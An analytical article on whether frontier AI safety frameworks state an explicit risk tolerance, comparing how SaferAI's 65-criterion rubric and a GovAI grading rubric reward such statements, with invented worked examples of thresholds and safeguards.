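# Explicit risk tolerance as a measure of the quality of frontier AI safety frameworks

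## What a risk tolerance is and where it would appear in a safety framework

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI company's policy for finding, measuring and limiting the catastrophic risks of its most capable models. Typical examples of these risks are a model helping a novice build a biological weapon, helping a criminal group shut down a power grid, or escaping its developer's control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

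According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), these policies exist to keep the risks of building and releasing advanced models at an acceptable level. A footnote in the March 2025 edition adds that there is no consensus on what counts as acceptable. A risk tolerance is a company's statement of that level, though a company can also leave it undefined. Several outside groups now grade frameworks, and they disagree about whether a good one has to state a risk tolerance.

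### What a framework contains and who has published one

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the nonprofit SaferAI, divides risk management into four components. In risk identification, the developer lists the ways its models could cause harm, using published research, testers who look for hazards not yet listed, and risk models, which break the path from a model's ability to a real-world harm into steps. In risk analysis and evaluation, the developer decides how much risk it will accept and picks measurable signs that a model is getting close to that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards: security to stop outsiders from stealing the model, filters and customer checks to stop misuse, and evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not itself cause harm. Risk governance settles who is responsible for each risk, who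 may challenge a decision, what the board oversees and what the public learns.

As of December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It sorted the frameworks' contents into nine common elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Nine also give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. None of the nine elements is a statement of how much risk the company accepts.

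Six other companies that had promised a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed them in late 2025. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* records that Anthropic's policy has gone from version 1.0 to version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a periodic assessment of AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached.

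Campos and colleagues place the risk tolerance at the start of the second component of their scheme. The developer sets it while planning a model, before the final training run, because the warning signs and the safeguards both depend on it.

### The 2024 commitments

Companies published most of these documents to fulfil the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the commitments. Four more joined later. The commitments are voluntary, and each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

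In paragraph II of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA's unofficial copy, 2024), the companies promise to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated". They also promise to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. Paragraph III covers the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds. Under paragraph IV, a company commits to continue developing or deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

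A closing note defines thresholds loosely. Companies may build them from "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other relevant factors, so long as someone can assess whether a model has breached them. A signatory can therefore meet paragraph II by naming an ability, such as giving expert-level help with a pathogen, without mentioning a probability. Paragraph IV is then hard to apply as written, because the company is supposed to compare the remaining risk with a threshold, and it cannot compare a risk with an ability unless it has worked out how the two relate.

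### Tolerance, appetite, and the risk that remains

The standard vocabulary of risk management is ISO 31073, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2022 and India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). ISO defines the level of a risk as the combination of its consequences and their likelihood, and nearly everything below depends on this definition.

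ISO separates two terms that people often run together. Risk appetite is the "amount and type of risk that an organization is willing to pursue or retain". Risk tolerance is an organisation's or interested party's "readiness to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives". Appetite concerns the risk an organisation takes on for the sake of some gain, and tolerance concerns what it will put up with after doing what it can to reduce the danger. A bank might aim for a loan book in which 2% of borrowers default, and stop lending if the figure reached 4%. The first number expresses its appetite and the second its tolerance. The British Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) draws much the same line between the level at which an organisation aims to operate and the level at which it is willing to operate, and concedes that many organisations use the two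 words interchangeably. (The note no longer accompanies HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, the government's general guide to risk management.)

ISO defines risk tolerance as a "readiness to bear" risk, which need not involve a number. NIST, the American standards agency, adapts this definition in its guidance on AI risk but does not prescribe a level. For a safety framework, it is more useful to define risk tolerance as the maximum risk an organisation will accept, ideally expressed as a severity of harm and its probability over a stated period.

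Frontier AI also differs in who bears the risk. ISO wrote its vocabulary for risks that organisations face, and the losses from a bank's bad loans fall first on the bank. An AI-assisted attack would mostly kill people outside the AI company. Campos and colleagues therefore define tolerance as the level of risk society is willing to accept from AI systems, although the company writes the figure in its own framework.

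Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. ISO notes that it can include risk nobody has identified, so a company's estimate of its residual risk may be too low even when every calculation is correct.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, ties it to whether a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The size of the marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a successful attack on a city's water supply is 1.0% a year without any AI model and 1.3% once a new model is on sale. The new model's marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. If rival models had already raised the chance to 1.2% and the company used that as its baseline, the marginal risk would be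 0.1 points, though the chance of a successful attack would still be 1.3%. A tolerance for marginal risk therefore needs a stated baseline. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices with biological weapons, for instance, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, while a risk threshold is a limit on estimated risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk thresholds by likelihood and severity. Their template is that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They treat ability as a proxy for risk. Ability is easier to test, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled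 they are, and how well society has prepared, so the same test score can correspond to quite different levels of risk in different years.

Koessler and colleagues list "risk tolerance" as another name for a risk threshold. The two overlap, but it helps to reserve "tolerance" for the outer limit. A company can set several risk thresholds below that limit that require milder responses, such as informing the board or running further tests. A framework's own labels can be misleading. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues would call capability thresholds.

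### Three ways to state a tolerance

A developer can state its risk tolerance more or less precisely. The statements in the table are invented, and the last row is included for contrast.

| Form | Invented example | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario that must not happen | "Our models must never enable an attack that cuts off a city's drinking water." | Described in words | None given |
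| Scenario with a probability | "The chance that our models enable an attack that cuts off a city's drinking water must stay below 1 in 1,000 per year." | Described in words | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Numerical severity with a probability | "The chance that our models enable an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below 1 in 100,000 per year." | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Severity definition (not a tolerance) | "We treat as catastrophic any event that kills more than 100 people." | 100 deaths | None given |

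A scenario with no stated probability is the least exact form of risk tolerance. Read literally, it sets the limit at zero, so a model that adds any chance of such an attack breaches it. Most people would read it as allowing some chance too small to worry about, but they would have to guess how small. It does at least name an outcome that the company rules out.

Adding a probability removes the need to guess. Campos and colleagues recommend this second form, which gives a number for probability but not for severity, for the near term because the severity of many AI harms is hard to quantify. For the long term, they prefer to express both as numbers, with severity measured in deaths or money.

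A company that sets a numerical tolerance still has to choose whether to limit the product of probability and severity or the two as a pair. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 10 deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, so only a limit on the pair distinguishes them. A company can also set several pairs, with lower permitted probabilities for larger death tolls. The period matters too, because a 1% chance per year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. So does the scope, because a limit for each model lets total risk grow with the number of models, while one limit for everything the company has released does not.

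### Why a severity definition is not yet a tolerance

Frameworks often describe the harms they cover by size, such as "events killing more than 100 people". The number determines which events the policy covers. It doesn't specify how likely such an event may become before the company changes course, so it isn't a limit on risk, though it is easy to mistake for one.

Two developers could both adopt the 100-death definition and still accept very different levels of risk. If one would go ahead with a model that carried a 1 in 20 chance per year of such an event, and the other would stop at 1 in a million, the first accepts a probability 50,000 times as high.

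Unlike a severity definition, a tolerance sets a limit that a risk estimate can be compared with. Suppose the company's analysts report a 0.4% chance per year that its newest model will contribute to an event with more than 100 deaths. If the framework only defines such events as severe, there is nothing to compare the 0.4% with. If it adds "and we will keep the probability of such events below 1 in 10,000 per year", the definition becomes a tolerance, and the model's estimated risk is 40 times the limit.

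Koessler and colleagues observed that in 2024, companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was, which leaves out a key component of risk.

### How tolerance, capability threshold and safeguards connect

In Campos and colleagues' scheme, a developer turns its risk tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. The two are paired, so if a model reaches a given KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach a given KCI threshold.

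An invented developer can show the steps. It adopts the second tolerance in the table, a chance below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) per year that its models enable an attack that cuts off a city's drinking water. Its risk model has three quantities: the number of groups that try each year with the model's help (N), the chance that a given attempt succeeds because of that help (p), and the share of attempts that the safeguards stop (s). For small probabilities, the yearly residual risk is roughly

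N × p × (1 − s)

and the developer needs this to stay below its tolerance, T.

Its experts estimate that ten groups a year would try. If a model solves fewer than half of a set of water-system intrusion exercises, they estimate that each attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding because of the model. Ten attempts give a risk of 0.05% a year, which is below the tolerance even without safeguards. If the model solves half the exercises or more, they estimate the chance at 1 in 500 per attempt. The risk from ten attempts is then about 2% a year, twenty times the tolerance. The capability threshold is therefore solving half the exercises.

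The same formula gives the safeguard standard. To bring 2% down to 0.1%, the safeguards must stop 95% of attempts. To leave some margin, the developer requires them to stop 97% in tests by outside attackers, which leaves a residual risk of about 0.06% a year. The developer might publish this rule: "If a model solves half of the intrusion exercises, we will not release it until our safeguards stop 97% of test attacks."

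Now suppose the developer tightens its tolerance tenfold, to 0.01% a year. The safeguards must then stop more than 99.5% of attempts at the higher level of ability. The capability threshold must also drop, because the weaker models' risk without safeguards, 0.05% a year, now exceeds the tolerance. According to Campos and colleagues, any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third.

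The hardest term to estimate is p, because there is no record of past attacks to base it on. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, who might judge which hacking task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. Their fictional example links a score on a hacking benchmark to a level of security and a yearly limit on economic damage, but they caution that such links are still hard to establish with current methods.

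## How two kinds of rubric treat the acceptable level of risk

Campos and colleagues wrote their scheme as advice to developers, and SaferAI later turned it into a scoring rubric. SaferAI's report *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, later revised) splits the scheme into 65 criteria and scores twelve companies against them. Six of the criteria depend on a risk tolerance.

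A year earlier, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a different test in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Graders would judge whether a framework would keep risk to an acceptable level if the company followed it. The paper does not specify that level, and none of its criteria covers whether the company has specified it.

SaferAI's criteria score a framework on the maturity of its risk management, judged against the practices of established high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's rubric scores a framework on its effectiveness, meaning the result it would probably achieve.

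### From a proposal to 65 criteria

Campos and colleagues began with a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who found five steps that most industries share: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. The review places setting the acceptable level of risk under planning. Campos and colleagues moved it to their risk analysis component because a developer may want a different limit for each type of risk, such as a limit on economic damage for cyberattacks and on casualties for biological weapons.

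Stelling and colleagues kept the four components and gave each a quarter of the total score. Graders mark every criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and the team weighted the criteria by its own judgement of how much each one matters. Firm wording scores higher than discretionary wording, so "we will keep risk below this level" would score higher than "we may consider this level". One researcher first scored three of the components and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

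Stelling and colleagues score only a company's published framework. SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on every public document, but Stelling and colleagues dropped that approach, partly because large companies publish more. A risk tolerance therefore earns no credit if the company states it only in a blog post or in the report accompanying a model, or if the board has adopted it but not published it.

The team also grades whether a framework describes a practice, not how good the practice is. They acknowledge that a company could set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having thresholds. Their grades for risk tolerance have the same limitation.

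### The criteria on tolerance, one by one

The table lists the six criteria with the points each contributes to a total of 100.

| Criterion | What graders look for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1.1 | A tolerance for every risk domain, at least in words | 2.33 |
| 2.1.1.2 | A probability attached to the tolerance in every domain | 2.33 |
| 2.1.1.3 | Numbers for both severity and probability in every domain | 2.33 |
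| 2.1.2.1 | Public consultation, or guidance from regulators | 0.88 |
| 2.1.2.2 | Reasons for accepting more risk than other industries do | 0.88 |
| 2.2.3 | A demonstration that thresholds and safeguards keep risk below the tolerance | 3.25 |

Criterion 2.1.1.1 requires the framework to set out the maximum risk the company is willing to accept in each risk domain. A scenario described in words is enough, and the company may use the same tolerance for several domains. Stelling and colleagues give the examples of economic damage for cyber risks and a number of fatalities for chemical and biological risks. Neither these examples nor their marking clearly separates a tolerance from a severity definition. xAI received 50% on this criterion for a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so a severity definition can earn about one point out of 100.

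**Criterion 2.1.1.2** also requires a probability, but the severity can be described in words. Campos and colleagues give the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A fully numerical tolerance also satisfies this criterion.

Criterion 2.1.1.3 (numbered 2.1.1.2 in the results chapter but 2.1.1.3 in the tables) requires numbers for both severity and probability. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal as a "product" of the two, which is a little misleading because their glossary's example limits them as a pair: less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. A company that limited expected deaths, which is a true product, would presumably also qualify. Graders give extra credit if one tolerance applies across all domains.

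These three criteria build on each other, so the previous section's forms of tolerance earn different scores. A tolerance stated as a scenario that must never happen can earn up to 2.33 points, a scenario with a probability up to 4.67, and a numerical severity with a probability up to 7. One well-drafted sentence that covers every domain can earn all 7.

**Criterion 2.1.2.1** concerns who had a say in setting the risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues believe regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process, and that developers should consult the public and regulators until that happens. For full marks, a framework needs a structured way of taking public input and must name some conditions under which the company has to get input from regulators.

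Under criterion 2.1.2.2, a company that accepts more risk than industries such as nuclear power or aviation has to justify the difference, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis showing that the benefits of its models offset the excess risk. The checklist has no entry for a company whose tolerance is as strict as aviation's, so graders would have to decide for themselves whether it deserves full marks.

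This is the only one of the five criteria on setting a tolerance where the level of the tolerance affects the score. A company that accepted a 10% yearly chance of an attack on critical infrastructure would score the same under 2.1.1.2 as one that accepted a one-in-a-million chance. The first company would lose at most 0.88 points for its looser tolerance.

**Criterion 2.2.3**, under the heading of putting the tolerance into operation, requires the company to justify, for each risk domain, its claim that its paired KRI and KCI thresholds keep the residual risk below the tolerance. The justification should break the path to harm into measurable steps, combine evidence with argument, and include a quantified level of confidence. The company may not base it on what other companies tolerate. In the previous section's invented example, the company would justify its thresholds by calculating that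 safeguards stopping 97% of attempts would leave a risk of 0.06% a year, below the limit of 0.1%.

A loose tolerance makes criterion 2.2.3 easier to satisfy. If the hypothetical developer raised its limit from 0.1% to 1% a year, it could show that safeguards stopping only 60% of attempts were sufficient. Under these criteria, a very permissive company loses a fraction of a point for its high limit, but that limit may make 3.25 points easier to earn.

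### What a stated tolerance is worth

Risk analysis and evaluation is worth 25 of the 100 points, and 8.75 of those (35%) are for setting a risk tolerance. Defining the tolerance is worth 7 points (80% of the 8.75), and the process for setting it is worth 1.75 (20%).

A company that started from zero on these criteria would gain 7 points by adding a numerical tolerance for every domain to its framework and changing nothing else. It would get no points for the process, because it consulted nobody, and nothing new under 2.2.3, because it has not shown that its safeguards meet the limit. Companies seldom start from zero, and one that already had 25% on criterion 2.1.1.1 for some description of unacceptable outcomes would gain about 6.4 points. The median total among the twelve companies was 18, so a typical framework would rise to about 24 by adding a sentence or two.

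The company could raise the gain to at most 8.75 points by consulting the public and regulators and comparing its number with those used in other industries. A full demonstration under 2.2.3 would raise it to 12, but that requires risk models, estimates and tests of the safeguards, which make up most of the work of managing risk.

The scheme gives 8.75 points for setting a risk tolerance, which looks odd beside its weights for the safeguards themselves. Under risk treatment, the security measures that protect a model from theft carry 4.375 points, and the measures against misuse of a released model carry another 4.375, for the same total of 8.75. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short carries 3.25 points. Safeguards do earn points elsewhere, for example 4.9 for the standards they must meet and 5 for continued checks that they work. Even so, a company can earn as many points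 for a few sentences about the acceptable level of risk as for pages of detail about encryption, access controls and misuse filters.

A company that never states a tolerance can still score up to 88 points if graders give it nothing under 2.2.3. It may well get some marks there, since Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind half marks for reasoning that connects its security levels with threats, although its framework has no numerical limit on risk. The checklists describe a capability threshold as a proxy for the tolerance, and a safeguard standard as the bar that keeps residual risk below the tolerance. A grader who read this literally could in principle refuse marks for any threshold in a framework without a tolerance, and the company could then lose all 25 points for risk analysis. The team did not mark that way, and gave credit for capability thresholds on their own.

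### A rubric built on "acceptable" risk

Alaga and colleagues have seven criteria, which they make more concrete with 21 indicators:

| Question about the framework | Criteria | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Would it keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
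| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Can outsiders verify this? | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion, any improvement would be marginal, and the effort is clearly proportionate to the stakes. An F means the framework completely fails and almost every part needs work. The indicators guide graders, who do not have to mark them separately.

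The rubric has no weights and, by design, no overall grade. Alaga and colleagues point out that a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else would not be praiseworthy. In a footnote, they suggest that anyone who wants one number might multiply weighted scores for the three categories, so that a very low score in any of them greatly lowers the result. (If each score is simply multiplied by its weight, the weights do not affect the ranking, because they change every company's result by the same factor.) Alaga and colleagues propose using the rubric in a survey of independent experts, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades), or an audit with access to confidential information. An auditor could take account of a risk tolerance that the company keeps private, which SaferAI's graders could not.

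Alaga and colleagues use the word "acceptable" in their definition of a safety framework, their credibility criterion and their description of an assurance process. They observe that there is no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own level. They define catastrophic risks as those that could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, and admit that these figures are somewhat arbitrary. The figures define severity but not probability. The paper also mentions that a framework could include quantitative risk thresholds covering both likelihood and severity. Two of them, Schuett and Anderljung, had written about such thresholds with Koessler in the same year, but none of the rubric's 21 indicators covers them.

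This leaves open whose standard a grader should use. If each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk, a grader would have to use that level, which the framework may not state. But Alaga and colleagues also call credibility an objective measure, separate from current best practice. They add that the ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until the developer can formally verify their safety. That suggests the grader should apply an independent standard.

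Two graders who agree on all the facts can still give a framework different grades. Both might estimate that it would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event with 10,000 deaths. If one thinks anything below 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, they might give the framework an A for credibility, while the other, who insists on 1 in a million, gives it an E. They disagree only about how much risk is acceptable, not about the framework's threat models or safeguards, but a survey that averaged their grades would report a C. The written reasons that Alaga and colleagues recommend collecting could reveal why the grades differed, and so could a Delphi workshop.

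### Where a missing tolerance still costs marks

A company that leaves its tolerance out would lose something under several of Alaga and colleagues' indicators, though no indicator makes the omission fatal.

The causal pathways should lead from the parts of the framework to its objective of keeping risk acceptable. Alaga and colleagues count risk thresholds among those parts, along with threat models and model evaluations. A framework without a risk tolerance doesn't define what level of risk is acceptable. The company can argue that its filters will reduce the number of successful attacks, but not that the reduction will be enough. A lenient grader might use their own judgment of what is enough.

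A risk tolerance is needed to judge some safety margins but not others. With a tolerance of 0.1% a year, the invented developer needed safeguards that stop 95% of attempts, so its 97% standard contained a margin. Without that tolerance, nobody could tell whether 97% was generous or inadequate. Alaga and colleagues, however, describe margins mainly in terms of capability. A company could put safeguards in place before a model reaches the relevant threshold, or use safeguards suited to a more capable model. It could do either, and so do well on safety margins, without stating a tolerance.

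Under transparency, the clarity indicator requires precise language without ambiguous terms, and "acceptable" is very ambiguous when nothing defines it. A framework that leaves the term undefined probably does even worse on the comprehensiveness indicator. Alaga and colleagues want descriptions complete enough for a third party to implement the framework independently, much as a scientist should be able to replicate a study. A third party could copy the company's tests and filters but could not replicate its decision that the remaining risk was low enough, because it would not know what the company had compared the risk with.

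The indicator on rationales covers the reasons for key choices, such as why the company considers certain safeguards adequate for a given level of ability. Judging safeguards adequate requires a standard, as judging a risk acceptable does. A company could offer a standard other than a risk tolerance, such as matching its competitors' safeguards, and a grader would then have to decide whether that was a good reason.

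Omitting an explicit risk tolerance affects a framework's grades for credibility, robustness and transparency, but has little effect on the three criteria about whether the company will keep its promises. How far the grades drop depends on the grader, but an otherwise excellent framework might lose one letter grade on transparency and perhaps one on credibility.

### Three schemes in between

In the safety frameworks domain, one of six in its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute combines SaferAI's subject matter with expert grades of the kind that Alaga and colleagues propose. The domain's four indicators follow SaferAI's four components. The risk analysis indicator covers whether companies translate "abstract risk tolerances into concrete, measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses". SaferAI shared its underlying evidence with the institute but has no part in the scoring.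 Reviewers from a panel of seven independent experts give each company a letter grade for the whole domain, weighing the four indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades.

A tolerance therefore has no fixed weight in the index. If reviewers weighted the four indicators equally and followed SaferAI's split within risk analysis, setting a tolerance would account for about 1.5% of a company's overall grade (one-sixth times one-quarter times 35%). Reviewers could give it far more weight if they thought it essential, or ignore it if they found it pointless. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight each reviewer gave it, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

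The evidence given to reviewers also affects what they count as a risk tolerance. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compiled a sheet with a row headed "Setting a Risk Tolerance". For Anthropic, the row lists capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and describes them as a qualitative boundary of acceptable risk. For OpenAI, it lists the "High" and "Critical" capability levels. For xAI, it lists two numbers: the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both are useful measurements of a model's behaviour, but neither limits the probability of a catastrophe. A reviewer who relied on the sheet could conclude that every company with a framework had set some kind of tolerance. SaferAI's graders, using a stricter definition, found that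 none of the twelve had stated one in numbers for both severity and probability.

In its 2026 recommendations, the Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable and risk-tiered. This comes close to requesting a risk tolerance, since a company can hardly tie a threshold to risk without some level of risk in mind, but the Institute does not recommend that companies publish the maximum risk they will accept.

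AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that he last updated in September 2025, covers many aspects of a company's safety practices beyond its framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Adding a sentence to one document would therefore probably change the total score very little, whatever the sentence contained.

In a 2024 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Titus listed nine criteria that a framework should satisfy, including clarity and robustness. Alaga and colleagues describe the list as giving conditions for a good framework but no scale for grading how well a framework meets them. A framework that doesn't define its "acceptable" level of risk is weaker on clarity under Titus's criteria, much as it is under Alaga and colleagues' criteria.

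### Two invented frameworks under both schemes

Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores highly on their 65 criteria to score highly on broader ones too, such as Alaga and colleagues' robustness and Titus's clarity. We can test this with two invented frameworks. Suppose that two companies, each with its own framework, face the previous section's threat to a city's water supply, where the risk without safeguards is about 2% a year, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people.

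Framework A contains a numerical tolerance: "We will keep the chance that our models enable an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 1,000 per year." The same limit applies to every domain. But the company's safeguards stop only 60% of attempts, which leaves a risk of 0.8% a year, eight times the limit.

Framework B states its risk tolerance only as a promise to keep risk "acceptable". But it forbids releasing a model that solves half of the intrusion exercises until safeguards stop 99% of test attacks by outside experts, and it justifies this standard with a threat model. The remaining risk is 0.02% a year, a fortieth of the risk under Framework A.

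Framework A's score depends on how it describes its weak safeguards, so the table includes two drafts. The vague draft includes a commitment to "appropriate filters and monitoring". The exact draft lists each filter, sets a standard of stopping 60% of test attacks, and includes test results showing that the filters meet that standard and a schedule for retesting them. The filters are the same in both drafts, and neither draft contains a calculation that connects the 60% with the tolerance. To keep the comparison simple, the table gives all three documents 30% on everything else. The marks are judgements about how SaferAI's graders would probably apply the criteria.

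| Criteria | Points available | A, vague draft | A, exact draft | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the tolerance (2.1.1) | 7.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Process for setting it (2.1.2) | 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standards for safeguards (2.2.2) | 4.9 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Showing that risk stays below the tolerance (2.2.3) | 3.25 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| The safeguards and evidence for them (3.1) | 12.5 | 10% | 75% | 75% |
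| Checking that safeguards keep working (3.2.2) | 5.0 | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Everything else | 65.6 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **100** | **28.9** | **44.2** | **38.8** |

Framework B scores ten points higher than the vague draft, which is the right order, but more than five points lower than the exact draft, even though its safeguards are far better. Framework A gains 7 points for its risk tolerance, and its failure to respect that tolerance affects only criterion 2.2.3, where it scores 1.6 points lower than Framework B. Precise descriptions of poor filters score as high as precise descriptions of good ones, because the evidence only has to show that the filters meet the company's own standard.

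A stricter grader could object that a 60% standard does not count as a safeguard standard, which the checklist describes as the bar that keeps residual risk below the tolerance. If Framework A got no points for its standards, it would lose 4.4 points and score 39.8, still one point ahead of Framework B. Framework B could overtake it most easily by adding a sentence that sets a numerical tolerance of 0.1% a year in every domain. With no other change, it would then score 45.8.

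The result is quite different under Alaga and colleagues' rubric, assuming the two companies deserve the same grades on feasibility, compliance, empowerment and external scrutiny. On credibility, Framework A deserves an E at best in either draft, because its safeguards would miss the company's own target by a factor of eight. Its robustness is also poor, because it has no margin for error in any estimate. Framework B might get a B on both criteria. On transparency, Framework A's exact draft might get a B, while Framework B might get a C because a reader cannot tell what the company means by "acceptable".

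Framework B's grade for credibility depends on how much risk the grader would accept. A grader who would accept a risk of 0.1% a year will find 0.02% low. A grader who would accept only 1 in 100,000 will find it twenty times too high, and might give a D. This is hardly a problem with Framework A, because the company has set its own standard and fails to meet it. Adding a tolerance to Framework B would give graders a common reference point and would probably raise its transparency grade to a B, but it would not make its safeguards any stronger.

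In these examples, the expectation holds for clarity but not for credibility or robustness. The exact draft of Framework A would score 44 points, ten more than the best published framework in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. Even a much higher score wouldn't rule the problem out, since a framework that scores zero under 2.2.3 can in theory reach 96.75. A framework would be unlikely to score that high without someone noticing the mismatch, because another 10 points depend on the company publishing its risk models and explaining how it built them.

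The invented case is also extreme. Companies that describe their filters in detail may tend to have better filters, so the expectation could hold on average even though it fails here. Nobody appears to have checked by grading the same frameworks under both schemes. The nearest comparison is with two broader scorecards, from AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, which both place Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues place Meta one point ahead, and attribute the difference to scope, because they grade only what a framework commits the company to do, while the other two also count things like published safety research.

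## The arguments for and against grading an explicit statement

Most of the literature argues that a company should decide how much risk it will accept. A company can do this privately, so showing that it should publish the decision takes further premises. Showing that a rubric should award marks for publishing it takes still more.

### Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's case for risk thresholds

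Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not anyone has worked out how much. In their example, a release adds 0.01% to the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. They think companies should set limits on such risks in advance.

One argument for an explicit limit on risk is that the public cares about the likelihood and severity of harm, while a company that limits only its models' abilities may pick abilities that turn out to be harmless. A limit on risk can also use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both hacking and biological weapons, which helps a company put its effort where the most risk remains. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates without a limit would help just as much with directing that effort.

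An explicit limit also ties a company's risk estimate to a decision, whereas a company that only estimates risk can file the estimate and release the model anyway. Once a model is finished, the company has strong incentives to conclude that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a limit chosen beforehand makes that harder. A limit would also let regulators set the level of risk and leave companies to find the cheapest safeguards that meet it, instead of writing rules about particular safeguards that might soon be out of date.

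Koessler and colleagues treat the difficulty of estimating risk as the main objection. Past incidents provide little data, so estimates depend on models and expert judgement. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on would-be attackers, so neither has all the information needed. A limit also gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates, or companies could divide a scenario among separate assessors so that no single assessor could easily steer the total. For a biological attack, different assessors would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, acquiring the agent, production, formulation and release.

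Companies might also object that they cannot be responsible for every use of a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues agree, but think this only means that a limit needs a defined scope, such as single large-scale events for which no downstream business could take responsibility instead.

They conclude that risk thresholds are "more principled" but capability thresholds are easier to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. For now, they say, risk thresholds "should only inform, but not determine" where the capability thresholds go. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given its risk estimates if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the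 estimates. Risk thresholds can also inform release decisions directly. If a model crosses one, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or run more tests with outside evaluators.

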